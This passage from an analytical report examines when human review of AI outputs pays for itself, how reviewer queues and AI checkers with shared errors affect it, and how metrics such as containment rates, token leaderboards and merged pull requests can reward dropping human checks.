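If an agent's *h* is 0.8*c*, a dollar of review prevents 80 cents of harm. If errors did not spread, the cheapest choice would be no review. With *b* at 1.5, however, people should review 92% of actions.

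A deployer that bears 37.5% of the harm treats *h* as only 0.3*c* and leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. Its own cost falls to 0.73*c* per action, but the cost to everyone rises to 1.57*c*, compared with 0.99*c* at the best level. (The 37.5% matches the threshold in the payments example only by coincidence.)

In this example, it is much safer to review too much than too little. Reviewing everything costs *c*, which is less than 1% above the lowest possible cost, while reviewing nothing costs 2*c*. This difference matters because Darapaneni and colleagues chose the conceptual model's values to illustrate the structure of the problem, and they say that nobody has estimated them from a real deployment.

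The model also treats *b* as fixed, although a deployer can often reduce it. A spending limit, or an alarm that stops the agent after three identical orders, would contain a mistake without anyone approving each action. In the same example, reducing *b* to 0.125 would make reviewing nothing the cheapest option. Reducing *b* may be a better investment than human review when approval is slow and the agent's actions are easy to reverse.

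Darapaneni and colleagues also propose capping the whole budget for controls at about 37% of the expected loss. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb derived this limit in 2002 for spending on information security, assuming that each extra dollar of protection prevents less loss than the one before. The cap could mislead anyone deciding on human review. If a review in the payments example cost $7, it would still be worth having, because it prevents $8 of loss. But $7 is 58% of the $12 expected loss, so the cap would rule it out.

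### Why deployers as a group check too little

Catalini and colleagues extend this comparison of costs to every task in an economy. In their model, an AI agent takes over a task when automating it costs less than a human wage. People can afford to check the result when checking costs less than *B*, the most the deployer is willing to pay for safety.

The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result is correct, divided by the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. The model includes this wait in the cost because somebody remains responsible for the undetected error during that time.

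Among tasks that are cheap to automate, the paper places those that are affordable to verify in the "Safe Industrial Zone" and those that are too expensive to verify in the "Runaway Risk Zone". In the payments example, the zone depends on how much of the cost of errors the company bears. A review saves the company $2, so it will spend up to $2 on one. Since a review costs $3, the payments fall into the Runaway Risk Zone, even though checking an invoice is easy. If the company bore the full cost of errors, it would spend up to $8 on a review, and the payments would fall into the Safe Industrial Zone.

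The model's externality term represents the harm that deployers leave for others. It is the volume of AI work multiplied by the share that nobody verifies and by the degree to which the system's aims depart from what people want. If that degree is 0.1 and people verify 400,000 of a million tasks, the term is 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 million, or 60,000. If the volume doubles and the number of checks stays the same, the term rises to 160,000. Harm therefore grows faster than the volume of work when the team of reviewers is fixed.

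A deployer keeps adding verification effort until the last unit costs as much as the harm it spares the deployer. If the cost of each extra unit rises in proportion to the effort already made, a deployer that bears a quarter of the harm does a quarter of the checking that would be best for everyone. A deployer that bears none of the harm does no checking. Deployers also learn from each other's checks, which produce tools, precedents and records of failures. Even a company that bore all the harm from its own errors might check too little, because its competitors would get part of the benefit for free.

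The model makes several debatable assumptions, including that unverified AI work adds nothing to production. In the example, 97% of unreviewed payments are correct, so this assumption exaggerates what an economy loses when checking falls behind. It doesn't undermine the conclusion that deployers check too little, because the simpler review rule gives full credit for correct work and still leads the company to drop a worthwhile review. However, Catalini and colleagues only sketch the undersupply result and leave the full treatment for a later version.

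The assumption that human limits keep verification expensive may also be wrong for some tasks. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that if checking is difficult only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, it should get easier as the tools improve. Catalini and colleagues partly accept this, since in their model better monitoring can shorten the time it takes to learn the truth. They also point out that some work, such as a mathematical proof, can be far easier to check than to produce.

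Finally, the model predicts that experience will decline as AI takes over the routine work on which junior staff learn, which would make verification more expensive. There is a little evidence of a related effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop, and it studied qualified doctors rather than trainees.

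### Reviewers with a queue

The $3 cost of a review covers the reviewer's time, but when the reviewer is busy, each review also delays the other work in the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI drafts and repairs any errors that get through. In the model, a reviewer should check a draft only when its risk of error exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other work. It falls when the errors that get through are more costly or review is more effective.

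In one of the paper's examples, reviewers check a draft if its risk of error is above 10.6%. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and the threshold rises to 32.9%. A draft with a 20% chance of being wrong would be checked in the first case but not in the second. Scrutiny therefore falls as errors become more frequent, even though every reviewer is behaving sensibly.

In the review rule, *c* should be the cost of review when the team has enough staff. Suppose a backlog at the payments company means that each $3 review also causes $6 of delay. The review now costs $9 and prevents $8 of loss, so skipping it makes sense while the backlog lasts. But if the company could hire more reviewers at $3 per payment, it would do better to hire them than to abandon the checks. If *c* included delays from a staff shortage, a company could understaff its review team and then cite the backlog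 as proof that review is too expensive.

Cutting review can also lengthen the queue it was meant to shorten. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes 30 minutes, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and takes about 2 hours 20 minutes to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. Yet if one task arrives every two hours on average, the typical wait before work starts rises from 33 minutes to 42, because occasional long repairs delay the tasks behind them. Waits are shorter with AI only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, which is close to the limit of what the team could handle by hand.

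If the team halves its review time to 15 minutes and the share of errors that escape doubles to 30%, review and repair together take 57 minutes per task instead of 51. A report that counted only review time would show a 50% saving.

### When less checking is justified

The review rule can justify less checking as well as more. For example, it would justify less if the payments system's error rate fell below the 1.125% break-even point.

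A large Swedish trial provides some of the best evidence that less human work can be safe. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's breast screening programme. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent scans with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That is roughly 1,100 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000.

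That fits the interim results from the first 80,033 women, in which reading work fell by 44.3%. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026). Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, according to Sánchez's review. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared by screening, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the AI group's rate met the trial's test for being no worse.

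The trial supports cutting the second reading for most women under this particular arrangement. The reduction in readings came from scans that the software rated as less risky, and researchers followed the women long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. The trial doesn't support removing radiologists altogether, because at least one still read every scan. The software both sorted the scans and helped radiologists read them, so the trial can't show how much each use contributed. It also did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

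*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective mammography study, AI alone detected cancers at a rate no worse than two radiologists. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. Among 900 people, it met accuracy targets that the researchers had set in advance with the US regulator's standards in mind. Both are narrow tasks with a clear right answer, which makes the error rate easier to measure before anyone removes the human check.

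Adding a person can even make results worse. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors making open-ended diagnoses from written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access often failed to use a better answer that was available to them. This was one trial with written cases, and the doctors were using the AI as an aid, not reviewing finished decisions, but it still shows why nobody should assume that *r* is lower than *p*. Yu and colleagues show that when reviewers replace a model's decisions with their own, accuracy rises only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive.

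The most accurate arrangement is not always the best one. An organisation may need a person to explain a decision, or to catch a rare kind of error that barely affects an average score. The law may also require human involvement in some decisions, regardless of the calculation's result.

### How many cases to audit before cutting review

A deployer that wants to drop a review because its system has become reliable first has to show that the error rate is low. It can do this by having people carefully check a random sample of unreviewed outputs. Finding no errors limits how common they are likely to be, but doesn't prove that there are none.

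If the true error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* random cases are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, that chance falls to 5% at about 2,995 cases, a figure that Lonkar also gives. A deployer that audits 3,000 random cases and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases approximates this upper limit, so 300 error-free cases give a limit of about 1%. If the audit finds one error, the deployer needs about 4,740 cases to support the same 0.1% limit.

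The size of the audit should depend on the cost of an error. The table assumes that a review costs $3 and that reviewers catch two thirds of errors. It gives the number of error-free cases needed to show that reviewing every case costs more than it saves.

| Cost of one error (*L*) | Review stops paying when the error rate is below | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 1.125% | 265 |
| $4,500 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
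| $1 million | 0.00045% | about 666,000 |

Auditing for ordinary errors is cheap. Even at $10 a case, checking 3,000 payments costs $30,000, or 1% of what the payments company spends on reviewing a million. But no realistic audit can justify dropping the review when errors are very costly. A clean record over a few thousand cases is weak evidence against an error that happens once in 100,000 decisions and costs $1 million each time.

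These figures also assume that the cases are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices based on the same supplier's template are not, because a system that misreads one may misread them all. If 3,000 invoices come from only 30 suppliers, and the system gets each supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong, the audit has in effect tested 30 cases, and the limit on the error rate is nearly 10%. Auditors can also miss errors. If they overlook a third of them, a clean audit of 3,000 cases supports a limit of 0.15% instead of 0.1%. An update to the model can also make an old audit irrelevant.

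### AI systems that check other AI systems

Since human review is expensive, many deployers will want a second AI system to do the checking. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested AI critics that review an agent's work and ask for revisions. Four critics together cost about 14 cents per task. At that price, a checker in the payments example would be worth having if it caught just over 1% of the errors.

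In the same tests, a second round of review raised one model's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered another's from 60.7% to 58.3%. A deployer therefore has to measure whether a checker helps its own system, just as it would with human reviewers.

The greater danger is that the checker and the system make the same mistakes. If they learned from similar data or are versions of the same model, they may misread an invoice in the same way. The checker then approves the error, and their agreement looks like confirmation. In *VeriHarness* (2026), an AI system challenged claims on which all ten runs of a model agreed, but failed to catch some of the shared errors. Repeating a task reveals random errors, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

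Human review can be worth its cost even when tests of an AI checker suggest otherwise, because the checker may miss the same errors as the system it checks. Suppose the payments company tests a checker on errors that its staff have planted, and the checker catches 90% of them. The company expects it to reduce the 30,000 errors in a million payments to 3,000. A $3 human review would then prevent only 80 cents of loss per payment, so dropping it would seem justified. But suppose half of the system's real errors are of a kind that the checker always misses. It misses those 15,000 and catches 90% of the rest, which leaves 16,500 errors. Human review would then prevent $4.40 of loss per payment, more than its $3 cost.

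Catalini and colleagues model this problem. When AI checks AI, the measured cost of verification falls and the share of work that counts as verified rises, while the system can drift further from what people want. They assume shared errors have a large effect but don't estimate it, and the effect probably varies a lot between pairs of systems.

A deployer can estimate how many of an AI system's errors get past an automated checker by having people audit a random sample of the outputs that the checker approved. Tests with planted errors can't replace this audit, because the people planting them may not think of the mistakes that both systems make. The checker can catch more errors if it has information that the first system didn't use. For example, a checker that compares the account number on an invoice with the supplier's verified bank details can catch a misreading that it would repeat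 if it only reread the invoice.

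## Checking what the organisation measures and rewards

Managers rarely use a formula like the review rule to decide whether to keep a human check. They usually have targets, and a check that is worth its cost can still make a target harder to meet. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of organisations that hoped for one kind of behaviour but rewarded another.

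The health claims division of a large insurer wanted staff to pay claims accurately, and it tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained, but those who received too much usually kept quiet, so the division mostly missed overpayments. Writing to a doctor to clear up an ambiguous claim would also have lowered the share of claims paid within two days, which was another target. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

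Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that such arrangements can be sensible, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. An insurer needs both speed and accuracy. It might reward speed, which is easy to count, and rely on training and professional pride to protect accuracy. Whether that works depends on how much the reward leads people to neglect work that nobody counts.

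### Why a strong bonus can do harm

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee or contractor who divides time between several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. In one of its examples, a client can measure whether a builder renovating a house finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail.

In the model, the builder will work a certain number of hours without any bonus and doesn't mind how to divide them between speed and detail, so the client can ask for a sensible balance. If the client offers even a small bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts every hour into speed, because only hours spent on speed earn extra. The model assumes that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless to the client, so the best bonus is zero. This result holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, whereas economists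 had often explained weak bonuses by employees' dislike of uncertain pay.

The builder's switch is total because hours on the two tasks are perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. Leaving out risk, it reduces to:

best bonus = value of one more unit of the measured task − (units of the unmeasured task displaced × value of each)

Suppose an extra unit of speed is worth $1, an extra unit of accuracy is worth $2, and each extra unit of speed displaces half a unit of accuracy. The best bonus for speed is then $1 − (0.5 × $2), which is zero. The displacement can also be negative, if doing one task makes the other easier. For example, a tool that shows staff the source of each answer might make them both faster and more accurate, and a bonus for speed would then do less harm.

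Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and that factories which use them often also monitor quality carefully. A deployer that increases its rewards for volume while cutting quality checks does the opposite.

Firms may be able to keep strong bonuses. Chaigneau (2026) shows in a model that a firm does best to hire managers who already care about the poorly measured part of the job. It can then pay them well for the measured part, because their own preferences stop them from neglecting the rest. For an AI system, that could mean putting it under a manager who dislikes errors more than the bonus scheme penalises them. This would work only if the firm could recognise such people and they kept caring about errors after years of working to the metric.

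### How distorted a metric is

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, distinguishes two properties of performance measures, distortion and risk. Risk comes from random noise in the measure. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that create value. A count of contacts handled without staff can be exact and still badly distorted, so checking that the count is correct won't reveal the distortion.

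A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose a support team decides how much effort to put into speed (*x*₁) and accuracy (*x*₂), on top of what it would do for a fixed salary. The value it creates and the metric its employer records are:

value = *v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂

metric = *m*₁*x*₁ + *m*₂*x*₂

The employer pays a bonus of *β* for each point on the metric. Effort costs the team (*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last, and neither side minds risk. The team adds effort of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives *x*₁ = *βm*₁ and *x*₂ = *βm*₂. The surplus, meaning value minus the cost of effort, is then:

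*β*(*v*₁*m*₁ + *v*₂*m*₂) − *β*²(*m*₁² + *m*₂²)/2

The surplus is largest where a small change in *β* makes no difference to it:

*β* = (*v*₁*m*₁ + *v*₂*m*₂) / (*m*₁² + *m*₂²)

Gibbons and Kaplan (2015) express the same result in terms of the angle between the two sets of weights. The best bonus gets weaker as the angle widens, and it secures a share of the attainable surplus equal to the square of the angle's cosine.

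Suppose accuracy matters twice as much as speed, giving value weights of (1, 2) for speed and accuracy, and the metric ignores accuracy, giving metric weights of (1, 0). The best bonus is then (1 × 1 + 2 × 0)/1 = 1. The team supplies one unit of speed and no extra accuracy, which creates a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5, a surplus of 0.5. If the employer could direct effort perfectly, the team would supply one unit of speed and two of accuracy, creating a value of 5 at a cost of 2.5, a surplus of 2.5. Even the best bonus on this metric therefore achieves only 20% of the attainable surplus.

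Now suppose cutting checks raises the metric, so its weights are (1, −0.5). The top line of the formula becomes 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5), which is zero, so the best bonus is zero. If the employer paid a bonus of 1 anyway, the team would add one unit of speed and remove half a unit of accuracy. The gain of 1 from speed and the loss of 1 from accuracy would cancel out, and the effort would be wasted.

| Metric's weights on speed and accuracy | Best bonus rate | Share of attainable surplus secured |
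|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 100% |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 90% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 20% |
| (1, −0.25) | 0.47 | 5% |
| (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0% |

A metric can be far from perfect and still work well if it puts some weight on accuracy, as the (1, 1) row shows. Problems begin when accuracy has no weight, and they get worse when removing accuracy raises the score.

A company may still want to pay a bonus on the (1, −0.5) metric if other people bear most of the cost of errors. If the company bore only 0.2 of that cost, it would value accuracy at 0.4 instead of 2, and its best bonus would be 0.64. The company and its team would together gain about 0.26, while customers would lose about 0.51. This is the cost-bearing fault again, and pointing out the distortion to the company won't correct it.

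Nobody knows these weights precisely for a real team, but it is often easy to find out whether removing a check would raise or lower a metric. In this model, the direction of that effect makes a large difference to whether a bonus is worth paying.

A metric can correlate well with past results and still be a poor one to reward. Gibbons and Kaplan's equations include random influences on both the results and the metric. If the same luck affects both, they rise and fall together whatever the team does. For example, a month of easy questions would raise both the number of contacts handled without staff and the number of satisfied customers. A manager might conclude that the first number is a good guide to the second, and then pay people to raise the first.

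### Wells Fargo and the experiments on surrogation

The US bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers, and it measured them by cross-selling, the number of products each household held. Branch staff had sales targets, and many opened accounts and cards that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016 US authorities announced penalties of $185 million. By then the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices. It later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised.

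The bank's bonus scheme had a simple safeguard, which was that an account generally had to hold some money to count. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, employees got round this by temporarily moving customers' own money into the new accounts. Some customers paid fees as a result. The bank paid far more than it could have earned from the accounts, including a $3 billion settlement in 2020, but only years after staff had collected their bonuses.

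Fear of missing a target explains much of what branch staff did, but it explains less well why senior managers kept treating the sales figures as good news. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argued in *Harvard Business Review* in 2019 that the bank had let the cross-selling number replace the strategy it represented. Accounting researchers call this surrogation.

In experiments reported in *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people making managerial decisions tended to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy, even when the choice that scored best worked against the strategy. Paying people on the measure strengthened this tendency, but it persisted when the researchers removed that pay, and even when favouring the measure cost participants money. Paying people on several measures instead of one weakened it.

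A follow-up study by the same researchers the next year found that managers were less prone to surrogation if they had helped choose the strategy, though merely discussing it didn't seem to have the same effect. Paul Black and colleagues (2021) later produced surrogation just by showing people a measure, even though no pay depended on it and participants were explicitly told it was no more important than other measures.

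These were experiments, so they can't show how strong the effect becomes over years in a real company, but they do give a reason not to rely on managers' own opinions of their metrics. A manager who has come to see containment as good service will sincerely report that service is improving. The results also suggest that cancelling a bonus may not be enough if everyone still sees the metric it was based on.

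### Containment and resolution rates

Containment rate is the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human. My AskAI, which sells customer service AI, says in its guide *What is Containment Rate?* (2026) that the measure began with automated phone menus. Callers who hung up in frustration counted as contained, and customers who abandon a chatbot are generally still counted that way.

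Many vendors prefer to report "resolutions", a term that suggests solved problems. The table gives My AskAI's account of what five vendors count as a resolution, with an example of a failure that each would count. My AskAI competes with the other four, and vendors revise their terms, so a buyer should check the current contract.

| Vendor | What counts as a success | A failure that could also count |
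|---|---|---|
| My AskAI | The conversation didn't go to a human | The customer believed a wrong answer |
| Zendesk | The ticket stayed closed for 72 hours | The customer discovered the mistake on the fourth day |
| Gorgias | The customer didn't reply | The customer gave up and phoned instead |
| Fin (Intercom) | A complete answer, or a set procedure that can end in a handover to staff | Staff still had to solve the problem |
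| Decagon | An internal "resolved" tag with unpublished criteria | An outsider can't tell |

A waiting period helps only with errors discovered before it ends. For example, a chatbot might wrongly tell a customer to buy a new part for a working device. If the part takes five days to arrive, the ticket will pass a 72-hour waiting period before the customer can find out that the advice was wrong.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a chatbot. It solves the problem for 500 of them, 150 give up, 150 leave believing a wrong answer, and 200 reach a member of staff. The containment rate is 80%, but the chatbot has solved only 50% of the problems. If the vendor charges $1 for every contact that doesn't reach staff, the deployer pays $800, including $300 for failures, which works out at $1.60 for each problem solved.

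Then somebody makes the "speak to a person" button harder to find, and half of the 200 customers who would have reached staff give up. Containment rises to 90% and the vendor's fee to $900, although the chatbot still solves 500 problems. The deployer's figures improve too, because its staff no longer spend time on those 100 customers. In that month's records, the only people worse off are the customers who gave up, and they are counted as successes.

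Containment rises by definition when customers lose access to a person, and with it the chance to appeal. It also penalises teams for having staff approve answers. If staff read every answer before the chatbot sends it, as in the opening example, every contact involves a person and the team's score is zero.

My AskAI argues that its resolution figure is accurate because the company makes handovers easy and charges per ticket, so it gains nothing by inflating the number. Easy handovers should reduce the number of customers who give up, but they don't help the 150 who believed a wrong answer.

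A manager who judged two of the company's clients by resolution rate alone would rank them far apart, though their customers seem about equally satisfied. One client deliberately sends most conversations to staff, so AI resolves only 26% of them, and its customer satisfaction score is 85%. The other resolves 80% by AI and scores 86%. However, My AskAI chose these examples, and satisfaction scores miss errors that customers haven't noticed.

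### AI usage targets at Amazon

Some organisations reward staff simply for using AI. In 2026 Amazon aimed to have more than 80% of its developers using AI tools each week. An internal leaderboard, Kirorank, also ranked developers by their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) reports that the leaderboard counted tokens, the small units of text that an AI model processes.

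Some developers set AI agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb Amazon's Kirorank leaderboard, and Amazon had to pay for the computing. It soon closed the leaderboard. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) reports that the company said Kirorank was a trial dashboard and had never been a formal or approved tool. Staff gamed the ranking whatever its official status, so anyone inspecting an organisation's metrics should include the unofficial ones.

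In an October 2026 memo to the company's developers, Amazon's senior engineers called measures such as token use, AI adoption and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", mainly because these are disconnected from what matters (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). They would rather measure long-term outcomes, but those take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends.

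The engineers still defend careful use of the metrics because, they write, the metrics have so far correlated well with results. Teams that have adopted AI most fully are delivering more, and those that haven't are falling behind. They advise managers to find out why teams in the lowest tenth for AI use are there, and to check that delivery has risen to match use among teams in the highest tenth. They say a developer who finds that AI doesn't help with a task should document the reasons, and that Amazon will treat this as a finding rather than a failure by the developer.

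This is a better use of a flawed metric than a leaderboard, because it treats a high number as a reason to ask questions rather than give a reward. Following the advice about the highest tenth could have exposed the agents doing unnecessary work. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because productive teams may simply use more AI. It was also observed before people had much reason to inflate their usage, and it may not hold once they do, as Goodhart's law predicts.

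The memo also describes the metrics as an appropriate way for engineers to think about their careers, but according to Human Resources Director it doesn't state whether formal reviews or promotion decisions use them. Amazon's Ring division, however, explicitly requires employees who want a promotion to describe how they have used AI, Fortune (2025) reported. They must also give the outcomes of their AI projects, which makes the rule harder to satisfy with needless activity.

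### Code output

A count of finished work seems closer to the organisation's goal than a count of tokens. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers during this effort.

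Output did roughly double in the tenth month. The researchers looked for signs that developers had gamed the target and found few. The median code change grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came from a rise that affected everyone at once, and they can't tell how much of it AI caused.

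Checking changed far more than the target could show.

| | Before the target | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Combined with the shares in the table, this growth implies that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, while the number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds. Reviewers as a group were therefore doing more careful work than before, but not enough to keep up with the volume. Most of the additional changes they reviewed were approved without comment.

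The researchers detected no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. A reversal also requires somebody to notice that a change was bad, and fewer people were now reading the changes. Bug fixes per developer rose faster than pull requests overall, and the records don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

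The company may have made the right decision. If AI reviewers catch most of what human reviewers used to catch, the review rule would justify fewer human reviews. The company can't tell whether they do from the number of merged pull requests, which would have doubled either way. To find out, it would have to audit the changes that no person had read.

The study is also relevant to Amazon's argument about correlation. Developers who adopted AI early were producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues before they adopted it. Anyone who had simply compared heavy users with light users would have credited AI with that existing difference.

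The size of the gain an organisation reports also depends on which stage of the work it measures. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases of finished software by 30%.

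The gap was wider still for lines of code. Agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of lines by 741% and the number of releases by 20%. A company that rewarded lines of code could report an eightfold increase in productivity while making only 20% more releases.

Even the number of releases overstates what users received. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in total use of new apps in the three months after launch. The data can't show whether many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

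The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the later steps that people still have to do, including code review, which limit how much gets through. Releases are a better metric than lines of code in that they reflect those limits, but they are also a riskier one. A manager who earns a bonus for lines of code has little to gain from abolishing review, because unreviewed lines still count, whereas one who earns a bonus for releases gains by removing whatever delays them, which may include human review.

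### Waste or missing checks

Rewarding token counts or lines of code mostly wastes the organisation's own money. The waste appears in its computing bills, where someone responsible for the budget can find it, and Amazon closed its leaderboard within weeks. Containment rates, paid resolutions and merged changes can improve when somebody removes a human check, but the resulting errors appear later and often fall on people who have no say in the metric. Inspectors with limited time should therefore start with metrics like these, even if the wasteful ones are more embarrassing.

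A usage target can weaken checking even when it doesn't reward anyone for dropping a check. If the target leads staff to produce twice as much AI output and the number of reviewers stays the same, each piece of work gets less attention.

Some measures of quality are dangerous too, because they depend on the checks they are supposed to protect. In the payments example, reviewers find 20,000 errors in a million payments. If the company judges the system by errors found, dropping the review reduces the count to zero. A company can similarly lower complaint counts by making it harder to complain.

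### The inspection

The inspection begins with a list of every number that affects somebody's pay, budget or promotion. Bonus plans and budget targets are the obvious sources, but the list should also cover promotion forms, informal rankings, figures managers present to their board, and fees in vendors' contracts. For each number, the inspector needs the exact definition, including what counts as a success and how long the organisation waits before counting it.

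For each human check (approval, auditing, monitoring or appeals), the inspector then asks how each metric would change if the check stopped tomorrow and the AI system stayed the same. Recalculating last month's figures is better than asking the people who work to meet them, given what the experiments on surrogation found. The table applies this test to the payments company, with invented uses for each metric.

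| Metric | What it affects | Effect of dropping review on a million payments | Does the metric look better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments made without staff | Team's bonus | Rises from none to 1 million | Yes |
| Processing cost per payment | Department's budget | Falls by $3 | Yes |
| Errors found before payment | Manager's quality rating | Falls from 20,000 to none | Yes, because nobody is looking |
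| Cost of correcting errors | Finance department's budget | Rises by $2 million | No |
| Tokens used | Informal ranking | Stays the same | No |

Everything that affects the people in charge of the review improves when they drop it. The only number that gets worse belongs to the finance department, which doesn't decide whether reviews take place. The table has no row for the $6 million that customers and suppliers lose, because the company doesn't measure that loss.

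If an incentive does discourage dropping human review, the inspector should compare its size and timing with those of the reward for dropping it. A penalty for customers' losses has little effect if it costs a manager $500 and dropping the review earns a $5,000 bonus. It may have no effect if the bonus is paid every quarter and most errors take six months to surface.

A "yes" in the last column means that nobody should accept an improvement in that metric as evidence that dropping the check was safe. The organisation still has to use the review rule to decide whether the check is worth keeping.

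## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

The review rule depends on *r*, the share of decisions still wrong after review, and a deployer can learn *r* only by testing its reviewers. The payments company's system gets 3% of payments wrong. If reviewers catch 67% of those errors, *r* is 1% and each $3 review prevents $8 of loss. If they catch 20%, *r* is 2.4% and the same review prevents $2.40. Review saves the company money only if reviewers catch more than 25% of the errors.

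The company's ordinary records would look much the same in both cases. The reviewers would sign off the same number of payments, and someone who approved every payment without reading it would still be right 97% of the time. Nominal oversight is review that takes place but catches few errors, because the reviewers lack time, skill, information or authority. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call it "fictional human oversight". They want organisations to evaluate whether reviewers can find and stop errors, since a count of completed reviews doesn't show either.

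### How a check loses its substance

Human review can stop working even if no one decides to end it. Suppose a reviewer at the payments company costs $60 an hour and checks 20 payments an hour, which gives the $3 cost per check. As volume grows, the company raises the quota to 100 an hour. The reviewer then has 36 seconds for each payment instead of three minutes, and the catch rate falls from 67% to 20%.

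The quota also makes it harder for reviewers to object. Approving a payment takes one click, but stopping one means writing down a reason and phoning the supplier. If that takes six minutes, each objection means the reviewer gets through ten fewer payments towards the quota.

The faster review costs only 60 cents. The table still assumes that the company bears a quarter of the cost of errors.

| | Cost per review | Loss prevented | Net benefit to everyone | Net benefit to the company |
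|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute review, 67% caught | $3.00 | $8.00 | $5.00 | −$1.00 |
| 36-second review, 20% caught | $0.60 | $2.40 | $1.80 | $0 |
| No review | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

For everyone combined, the hurried review is better than none but much worse than the review it replaced. The company is no worse off with a hurried review than with none, and can still tell customers and courts that a person approved every payment. That may be one reason organisations keep weak checks instead of abolishing them. A hurried review also leaves a reviewer to take the blame, in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

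A check can also get worse without getting shorter, if reviewers still spend three minutes on each payment but have stopped looking closely. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey in which the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor most threatened their AI safety. The most common answer, at 34%, was reviewers deferring to the system, followed by misaligned incentives at 27%. The survey collected opinions, so it doesn't measure how many errors bank reviewers miss.

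### Cigna's PxDx system

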